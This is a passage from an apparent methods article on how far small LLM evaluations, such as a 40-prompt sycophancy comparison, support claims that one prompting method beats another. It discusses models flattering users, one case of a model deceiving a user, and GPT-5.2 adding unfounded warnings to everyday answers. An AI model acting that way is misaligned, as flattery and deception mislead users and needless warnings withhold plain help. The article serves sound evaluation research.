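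Keeping the pairs together does not help if each call still counts as a separate prompt. The split becomes 16 to 4 and the p-value 0.01. Counting calls as prompts would raise the exact test's false positive rate from about 2% to about 13% if A and B did not differ, 20% of prompts were discordant and the judge always repeated itself. The problem gets worse with more calls. With ten identical calls per answer, even the original split of 5 to 3 becomes 50 to 30, with p = 0.03.

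The remedy is to average the two labels for each answer, subtract B's average from A's on each prompt, and analyse the 40 differences. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns of a similar error in psychology experiments on language models, where researchers treat repeated answers from one model as answers from different participants.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

Most published confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (ICML 2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue against using these intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items.

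They tested the intervals on simulated evaluations in which they knew the true success rate. For each type of comparison, they drew 100 true rates and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items and less often in smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data, were also too narrow.

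For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that the observed result would not contradict, with the standard error calculated at that rate instead of the observed one. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and updates on the labels, which gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + yeses and 1 + noes. They also tested an exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is safe but usually wider than necessary. Here is how three of the intervals compare for 40 answers:

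| Sycophantic answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 | 16% to 44% | 18% to 45% | 18% to 46% |
| 1 of 40 | −2% to 7% | 0.4% to 12.9% | 0.6% to 12.9% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0.1% to 8.6% |

When 12 of 40 answers show the behaviour, the choice of interval method hardly matters. When only 1 does, the normal approximation gives an interval that includes impossible negative rates and has an upper limit that is far too low. When none do, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that 40 answers are enough to prove the behaviour never occurs.

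Bowyer and colleagues compare two methods on the same prompts using a Bayesian model that estimates both rates and their correlation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* favours the simpler Bonett-Price interval, which adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of prompts before applying the usual formula. In its simulations with 15 to 100 items, both methods' intervals contained the true difference about 97% to 98% of the time on average. In the worst scenario, the Bonett-Price interval contained it 91.7% of the time and the Bayesian interval 89.0%, so either is a reasonable choice. For the running example, the Bonett-Price interval for B's improvement runs from −10 to +19 points. If A and B had received the same label on every prompt, it would run from −7 to +7, whereas the normal approximation would again give an interval of zero width.

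The bootstrap's reliability depends on the data. On simulated paired labels, many of them deliberately lopsided, basic bootstrap intervals contained the true value 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. On subsets of real benchmarks, they contained it 83% of the time with 15 items and 95.5% with 100. The bootstrap is therefore riskiest for very small sets and rare behaviours.

All of these intervals are too narrow if the prompts are variants of a few templates. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave accurate intervals at every size. For the score of a single model, Qiu used a simpler method, multiplying the width of an ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, estimated from earlier results on similar problems. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98%, even when all 40 programming tasks came from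 one repository and so gave no information about differences between repositories.

### When no answer shows the behaviour

Suppose none of B's 40 answers is sycophantic. If the true rate were r, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)⁴⁰. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of answers, gives a limit of 7.5%. The Wilson limit in the table is slightly higher because it comes from a two-sided interval. For many behaviours, a 7% failure rate is high. A chatbot that misled users in 7% of relevant conversations would mislead many people, yet it would have a 1 in 20 chance of passing this evaluation with no failures.

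The researcher needs 299 answers without a case to lower the limit to 1%. The answers must also be independent, so ten answers to each of four prompts would not replace 40 prompts. The judge may also miss cases. If its sensitivity is 85% and it flags none of 40 answers, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 8.5%.

Finding no sycophantic answers from one method is also weaker evidence of a difference than it may seem. If method A gives 5 sycophantic answers and method B gives none, the exact p-value is 0.063.

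### Ceiling effects and unrepresentative prompts

Method B can improve on method A only on prompts where A fails. If A gives 4 sycophantic answers in 40, a perfect B would do better on four prompts and worse on none, which gives an exact p-value of 0.125. Significance requires at least six prompts in B's favour, so no method can do significantly better than A unless A is sycophantic on at least six prompts. The researcher can check for this ceiling effect by running A alone before testing B.

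Ceilings also make improvements look smaller. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that when a model already passes most tasks, a large gain in ability may raise the score only slightly, because only the hardest tasks remain. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* compares two sets of documents using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, because accuracy was about 20 points higher on one set than on the other. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is as large as one from 90% to about 93%. Using log-odds makes effects comparable, but it doesn't increase the number of failures in a set that has hardly any.

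A prompt set can also be unrepresentative, which a confidence interval doesn't measure. If the user is wrong in all 40 prompts, a method that makes the target model contradict everyone will get a perfect score. Anthropic faced this problem when testing whether Claude searches the web at the right times. Testing only questions that need a search would have rewarded a model that searches for almost everything, so the team added questions that the model should answer from memory. The sycophancy evaluation also needs prompts in which the user is right.

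The mix of topics also affects the average score. Qiu simulated small evaluations drawn from a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, giving each code repository the same chance of selection regardless of how many tasks it contributed. Average scores were 3 to 4 points lower than on the full benchmark. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of the gap, but researchers can do this only if they know the make-up of the full population. They can't do it for flattery, because nobody has a complete list of the situations in which users invite it.

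### Seven base prompts in 26 rewordings

A five-day project in 2026 shows how a small prompt set can leave a question open despite thousands of answers. Participants at the end of an AI safety training programme tested whether rewording alignment evaluations changes the results. They used three evaluations, which measured honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy, and language models judged the answers. A model rewrote each base prompt in 26 ways, with changes ranging from formatting to tone and framing. The participants then gave the original and reworded prompts to 14 target models.

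The evaluation used only two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion, and three for sycophancy, to keep repeats affordable. Every model answered each base prompt 20 times in its original wording and 4 times in each rewording. The whole run cost about $80.

The participants expected stronger models to be less sensitive to wording and deeper changes to have larger effects, but they found no clear trend. Most effects were inconsistent across models and evaluations, and many scores were near 0 or 1, leaving little room for change. In the sycophancy evaluation, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original did. The clearest pattern was that presenting the situation as hypothetical increased sycophancy, especially in weaker models. The participants acknowledged that they had picked this result from many and that a few Llama models accounted for much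 of the link with model strength. With 26 rewordings and three evaluations, about four of the 78 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

The repeats measured each model's behaviour on those seven prompts fairly well, but they could not show whether a rewording has the same effect on other prompts, which both hypotheses were about. With three base prompts, even a change in the same direction on all three has a p-value of 0.25. Using several target models does not solve this, because they all answered the same prompts.

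The sycophancy evaluation used 372 answers per model. That would have been enough to ask 186 base prompts twice, once in the original wording and once as a hypothetical. With yes/no labels, and if the label differed between the two wordings for 20% of prompts, this design could have detected a difference of about 9 percentage points. It would have tested one rewording instead of 26, but it could have given a usable result for that rewording.

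### What small sets are good for

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, on the grounds that early changes to a system often have large effects. Large effects can be detected with that few prompts. Suppose a change cuts sycophancy from 30% to 5%, improving the answers to 27.5% of prompts and worsening the answers to 2.5%. With 40 prompts, even the strict exact test would detect the improvement about 84% of the time.

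The exact test also distinguishes between the two differences that Tang and Khanna found on their 40 sycophancy items. The drop from 11 sycophantic answers to 1 is significant (p < 0.01) whichever items those answers came from. The difference between 11 and 14 is not significant even in the most favourable case, where only three items changed, all in the same direction.

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* argues that underpowered psychology studies mostly produce negative findings and false positives, so they are unlikely to add much insight. That criticism is fair for tests of 5-point differences with 40 prompts, but 40 prompts are enough when the expected difference is 25 points.

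A small evaluation can also show that a behaviour is possible. One confirmed case of a target model deceiving a user refutes the claim that it never does. A person has to confirm the case, because a judge with a specificity of 95% would wrongly flag about two of 40 harmless answers. Forty answers have an 87% chance of including at least one case if the behaviour occurs in 5% of answers, but only a 33% chance if it occurs in 1%.

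One person can also read every answer in a small set. In an example from Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark. A researcher then found faults in the tasks and the grading, such as a rule that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer had more decimal places. After the team fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. A larger sample with the same faults would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong score. In the running example, one person could read all 80 answers in an afternoon and see whether B's answers correct the user or only sound firmer.

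Psychologists have a separate tradition of small studies that measure each participant intensively. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend this design by arguing that each participant is a complete experiment, which the next participant replicates, and that larger samples do not make up for weak measurement or poor control over error. The equivalent here would be a handful of prompts with perhaps 100 answers to each under both methods. If sycophancy on one prompt fell from 60% to 30%, the result for that prompt would be beyond reasonable doubt, and the researcher could check whether it recurs on the next. This design suits questions about how a method works on particular prompts. An evaluation with forty prompts and one answer to each lacks the repeated measurements of this design and covers fewer prompts than a large evaluation.

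A pilot with 40 prompts can expose ambiguous prompts, ceiling effects and faulty judge instructions before the researcher pays for a full evaluation. But the difference observed in the pilot is a poor basis for planning that evaluation, because Gelman and Carlin warn that preliminary results interesting enough to follow up tend to be overestimates.

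## When is it justified to call one prompting method strictly superior?

Calling method B strictly superior to method A is justified if the claim specifies what B is better at and B has passed a test of every part of it. The phrase can mean at least four things, and the running example supports none of them:

| B is better than A | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| on average, on one measure | A significant difference on that measure |
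| on at least one measure, and no worse on the others | A significant difference on one measure, and a test on each of the others that rules out a loss large enough to matter |
| on every prompt | Repeated answers to each prompt, with B ahead on all of them |
| with any target model and judge | The same advantage with several target models and judges |

Pareto dominance comes closest to what most readers would understand by "strictly superior". It means that method B is at least as good as method A on every measure and better on at least one, so nobody has a reason to prefer A. The claim that B has a better average on one measure is much weaker.

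### One worse prompt is enough

The claim that B is better on every prompt is the easiest to refute, because a single prompt on which B does worse is enough. In the running example, B did worse on 3 of the 40 prompts.

It is less clear that B makes the target model more sycophantic on those three prompts, because each has only one answer per method, and even two samples of A received different labels on 7 prompts. The researcher could collect 20 new answers to each of the three prompts under each method. Suppose that on one prompt, 2 of A's 20 answers and 10 of B's 20 were sycophantic. Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate groups of answers, gives p = 0.014, or 0.04 after multiplying by three for the three prompts tested. That result would refute the claim that B is strictly superior, even if B had a much better average.

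Proving the claim is much harder. Even if B did better on all 40 prompts with unlimited answers to each, it could still do worse on up to 7% of other prompts of the same kind. This figure comes from the calculation used earlier for a behaviour that never appears in 40 answers.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, show how large the exceptions can be. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 difficult science questions, 100 times each with every prompt. Two of the prompts differed only in whether they began with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". With GPT-4o, one wording scored 61 percentage points higher than the other on one question and 63 points lower on another. They list the ten largest gaps in each direction without correcting for the number of questions compared, but 17 of these 20 gaps would remain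 significant even after a strict correction. Over the whole set, the share of questions that GPT-4o usually got right differed by only 4 percentage points between the two wordings, which was not significant.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no worse"

Finding no significant difference on the other measures does not show that a method has no downside, though researchers sometimes argue that it does. The fewer prompts an evaluation has, the more likely it is to miss a real downside. With 40 prompts, if the two methods score differently on 20% of them, a 10-point increase in sycophancy has only a 31% chance of producing a significant result. With five prompts, the exact McNemar test can never give a significant result, so it would miss a downside of any size.

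The mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of those articles drew that conclusion from a non-significant result.

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante (2024) tested five techniques that were supposed to affect reasoning, including chain-of-thought prompting, on six models and found almost no significant differences. This is a reason to doubt that the techniques have large, general effects, but it does not show that they have no effect.

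### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

A non-inferiority test can support the claim that B is not worse than A by more than a stated margin, which is the largest loss the researcher is willing to ignore. The test starts by assuming that B is worse by at least that much, and B passes if the data contradict this. At the 5% level, this happens when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

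An equivalence test, the basis of Kaplan's equivalence bounds, adds a second one-sided test to also rule out a large gain. Lakens traces the method to drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

In the running example, the 90% interval runs from B being 7 points worse to 17 points better. B fails a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin because a 7-point loss is still plausible. It would pass with a 10-point margin, so the researcher has to fix the margin in advance, as with an equivalence bound.

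Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, suggest basing the margin on practical questions, such as what size of effect would change a decision. When there is no theoretical or practical basis for a bound, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. In small evaluations, that bound is too lenient to support a claim of "no worse". With 40 prompts it would be about 21 points, so an increase in sycophancy from 30% to 50% would fall within it.

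The number of prompts for a non-inferiority test at the one-sided 5% level with 80% power is:

n = 6.18 × (D − d²) / (m + d)²

D is again the share of discordant prompts, m is the margin and d is B's true advantage, which is negative if B is worse. If the two methods are equally good, d is zero and the formula reduces to 6.18 × D/m². An equivalence test for two equally good methods uses 8.56 instead of 6.18 because both of its tests have to succeed. With 20% discordant prompts, the requirements are:

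| Difference or margin | Detect a true difference of this size | Rule out a loss of this size | Rule out a loss or gain of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,900 | 3,100 | 4,300 |
| 5 points | 620 | 500 | 690 |
| 10 points | 150 | 120 | 170 |

At the one-sided 5% level, showing that B scores no more than 5 points below A takes about 500 prompts if the methods are equally good, 120 if B is actually 5 points better, and about 1,400 if B is 2 points worse, which is within the margin. At the stricter 2.5% level, it takes about 630 prompts if the methods are equally good.

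A judge that shrinks differences makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because a real loss looks smaller than it is. The earlier judge shrinks differences by a quarter, so a true loss of 5 points appears as 3.75 points. The researcher must therefore use 3.75 points as the margin for the measured difference, which raises the number of prompts needed from about 500 to 880. A claim of "no worse" also needs a positive control, because every method would pass with an insensitive judge.

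A method can pass both a superiority test and an equivalence test. Suppose method B is ahead of method A by 2 points on 4,000 prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.4 points. B is significantly better, but the whole interval is within a 5-point equivalence margin. It is accurate to say that B has a better average, but the improvement may be too small to justify a longer prompt.

### No worse on any measure

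Method B could reduce sycophancy but also make the target model contradict users who are right or lecture people who asked a simple question. Claiming that B has no downside requires measuring each of these possible harms.

*Automated Prompt Testing*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a harm of this kind. The prompt under test asked models to look for hidden consequences in technical problems. In 200 comparisons on tasks with a hidden moral dimension, answers without the prompt never won. The author then tried the prompt on ten everyday questions, such as how to repair a bike or cook chicken tikka masala. GPT-5.2 added an unfounded concern to all ten answers, and GPT-5.3-Codex added none. Even with only ten questions, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

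Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, found a trade-off between two tasks. After generic rules were added to its prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B extracted data in the required format in 22 of 30 cases, up from 4. But it gave answers with the required citations and content in 9 of 30 cases, down from 26. If the cases are independent, this drop is significant (p < 0.001) regardless of which ones changed between passing and failing. Half the citation cases were generated from templates, however, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

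An earlier comparison in Commey's appendix is a less convincing example. An "improved" prompt raised Llama 3's success at following instructions from 53% to 67% (from 8 to 10 of 15 cases) and lowered its success at extraction from 100% to 90% (from 20 to 18 of 20). The model answered each case once, and neither change is close to statistically significant.

Testing many measures also makes it harder to support a true claim. Suppose B is exactly as good as A on five independent measures, and each non-inferiority test has 80% power. The chance that all five tests succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33%. For an 80% chance overall, each test needs about 96% power, which raises the number of prompts needed for a 5-point margin from about 500 to 900. If the measures are correlated, as they may be when they come from the same answers, the chance of passing all five tests at 80% power each is higher than 33% but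 cannot exceed 80%.

The five non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the claim requires all five to pass. The search for an improvement does need one, because if A and B were equally good on five independent measures, two-sided tests at the 5% level would find a false improvement on at least one about 12% of the time. The researcher can avoid this by naming the measure on which B should be better in advance, or by dividing the significance threshold by five.

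Two reasonable measures can also favour different methods. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) compared prompts for detecting toxic comments in six languages. One prompt raised the lowest score among the languages by 3.4 points, and another raised it by 2.4. But on Amharic, which had the lowest score at the start, the first prompt gained 5.5 points and the second gained 6.1. The lowest score rose by less than Amharic's because German became the weakest language once Amharic had improved. The gaps between the two prompts are small, but a researcher who could choose the measure after seeing the results could name either prompt as the winner.

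### Other target models and other ways of scoring

Marchenko and Somov also tested whether improvements carry over to other target models. Four prompts significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the group that started out worst. The same prompts produced none of these gains with GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and three of the eight results on those two models were significant losses. Picking the best prompts on Gemma would have exaggerated their gains on Gemma, but it would not explain significant losses on other models. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the prompts were fitted to Gemma's particular errors.

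The effect of a prompt also varied between models in other comparisons. The rules that reduced citation compliance for Qwen in Commey's experiment raised it slightly for Llama 3, from 19 to 22 out of 30. Meincke and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini usually got more questions right with the polite wording than with the command (p = 0.006), while GPT-4o tended to do better with the command. An evaluation with one target model therefore supports a claim about that model only. Testing two or three more can show that an advantage is not general, but not that it holds for every model.

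The scoring method can matter as much as the target model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 different wordings of the instructions. When they scored Gemma 2 on one multiple-choice test by the probability it assigned to each option, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across wordings. When a judge model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points, so much of the apparent effect of wording had come from the scoring.

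Wording can still matter. Human annotators checked answers to a sample of questions from all six of Hua and colleagues' tests. On 27% of the questions, the 12 answers to different wordings included both right and wrong ones. All the wordings also asked for the same thing, whereas method B is meant to change what the target model does.

Scoring rules may also explain a reversal in Commey's results. With the plain prompt, Llama 3 passed every extraction case in the earlier comparison but none in the later one. The later comparison failed even correct answers if they had extra text around the data. In that comparison, Llama 3 passed 28 of 30 cases with the full "improved" prompt. If the scoring program had ignored the extra text, the improvement might have been much smaller.

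Meincke and colleagues give an example in which whether one prompt beats another depends on the pass mark. When the prompt specified an answer format, the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly on all 100 attempts was 12 percentage points higher. When a question needed only a majority of correct attempts to pass, the formatted prompt scored 1.5 points lower, a non-significant difference. The formatted prompt made the model more consistent without increasing the number of questions it usually got right.

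A behavioural evaluation scores answers using a judge model and its instructions, and the judge may be more accurate on one prompting method's answers than on the other's. To claim that one method is better "across judges", the same difference must therefore appear in other judges' scores, and human labels are needed to check that the judges don't all share the same error.

### Choosing the best of many methods

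Researchers rarely write just one alternative to a plain prompt. Suppose the researcher in the running example had tried ten versions of B on the same 40 prompts, and all of them were exactly as good as A. The difference between A and any one version has a standard error of 7 points, to which A and that version each contribute about 5 (their squares add). The highest of ten independent normal values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version would appear to beat A by about 7.7 points on average, which is more than B's observed advantage of 5 points.

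Marchenko and Somov made a similar comparison with real data. They measured how much each of 36 prompts improved toxicity detection for whichever of eight groups had the lowest score. The best prompt gained 1.9 points. By resampling, they estimated that the best of 36 would gain 2.7 points on average if none were truly better than the starting prompt. On another task, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, significantly more than the 1.4 expected by chance. This comparison can separate a real improvement from a lucky one, provided the researcher reports how many methods were tried.

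The exaggeration can grow when a program keeps revising a prompt and testing it on the same items. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions over 20 rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored higher on a set of selection items. They also measured accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. The final score on the selection items was higher than that accuracy by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256.

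A prompt optimiser's reported improvements can be inflated even when it starts from a good prompt. Hu and Tang started the optimiser GEPA from its own best earlier program and gave it 16 items for selection. The reported improvement was 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

The remedy is to choose a method on one set of prompts and measure its advantage on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends separate development and evaluation sets for this reason, even though the model is not trained on either. In the running example, the researcher could use the 40 prompts to pick a version of B and then compare it with A on about 620 new ones. The new prompts should not be paraphrases of the old. If the researcher picks another version after seeing the new results, they need a further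 set of prompts to test it.

Scoring on new prompts removes the bias from selection but not the sampling error. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 new items removed the average exaggeration, but a typical estimate was still off by about 6 points.

Selecting tasks creates the same problem as selecting methods. The replication in *Automated Prompt Testing* collected new answers to the 20 tasks on which the prompt had worked best. According to the post, this shows how well the effect repeats on favourable tasks but overstates its average size.

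### Rewriting an overclaimed sentence

A researcher might summarise the running example like this:

> Method B is strictly superior to method A: it reduces sycophancy, and a second round of judging confirmed the improvement.

The data support something closer to this:

On 40 prompts, the judge labelled 10 answers sycophantic under method B and 12 under method A. B did better on 5 prompts and worse on 3 (p = 0.73). The 90% interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points worse for B to 17 points better, so we cannot tell which method is less sycophantic.

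The new version gives the counts and the interval because "reduces" implied an effect on prompts of this kind in general. It drops "confirmed" because the second round scored the same answers with the same judge. "Strictly superior" is unsupported in any of its meanings, since B was worse on some prompts and the researcher used one measure, one target model and one judge.

With a larger evaluation, the researcher could make a stronger claim. If B were 5 points better on 620 new prompts, they could write that B lowered this target model's judged sycophancy by 5 points on average (95% interval 1.5 to 8.5). If B also passed a non-inferiority test for factual accuracy with a 5-point margin, they could add that any loss of accuracy was probably smaller than 5 points.

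### When a best guess is enough

A developer who has to choose a prompt today for everyday work often needs only a best guess, not proof that one method is superior. If A and B cost the same and switching back is easy, there is no reason to prefer A just because B's advantage is not significant. With 40 prompts and a true difference of 5 points, the better method will score higher about three times in four. Choosing the higher-scoring method would give a result 1.2 points worse on average than always choosing the better one, compared with 2.5 points worse for a coin toss. Tomek and colleagues consider strict yes/no rules unnecessary in some exploratory work, and *Automated Prompt Testing* calls informal testing fine for most prompts.

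The method with the better score is not always the best guess, however. Hu and Tang show that it depends on how often changes of this kind help. For a single new method, they derive this threshold:

required measured gain = average harm × (standard error / spread of true effects)²

The average harm is how much worse such changes make results on average. If it is zero, any measured gain is enough reason to switch. But suppose earlier rewrites of the system prompt made sycophancy 3 points worse on average, and their true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points. If the measured gain had a standard error of 7 points, it would need to be about 6 points to justify switching to a new method. B's gain of 5 points would fall just short, so the best guess would be to keep A.

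Harmful changes were common in Hu and Tang's experiments. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were improvements. Even so, none of the stricter acceptance rules they tested did better over whole runs than keeping whichever prompt scored higher. Keeping the higher-scoring prompt is therefore a reasonable way to choose between prompts, although the resulting scores are a poor estimate of the improvement.

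The reply does not cover published claims, because other people may rely on them without knowing how uncertain the choice was. It is also weak when a change is hard to reverse or could cause harm that the evaluation did not measure. In *Automated Prompt Testing*, a best guess based only on the tasks the prompt was written for would have favoured using the prompt with GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 was given the prompt, it warned about food safety in its answer on chicken tikka masala.
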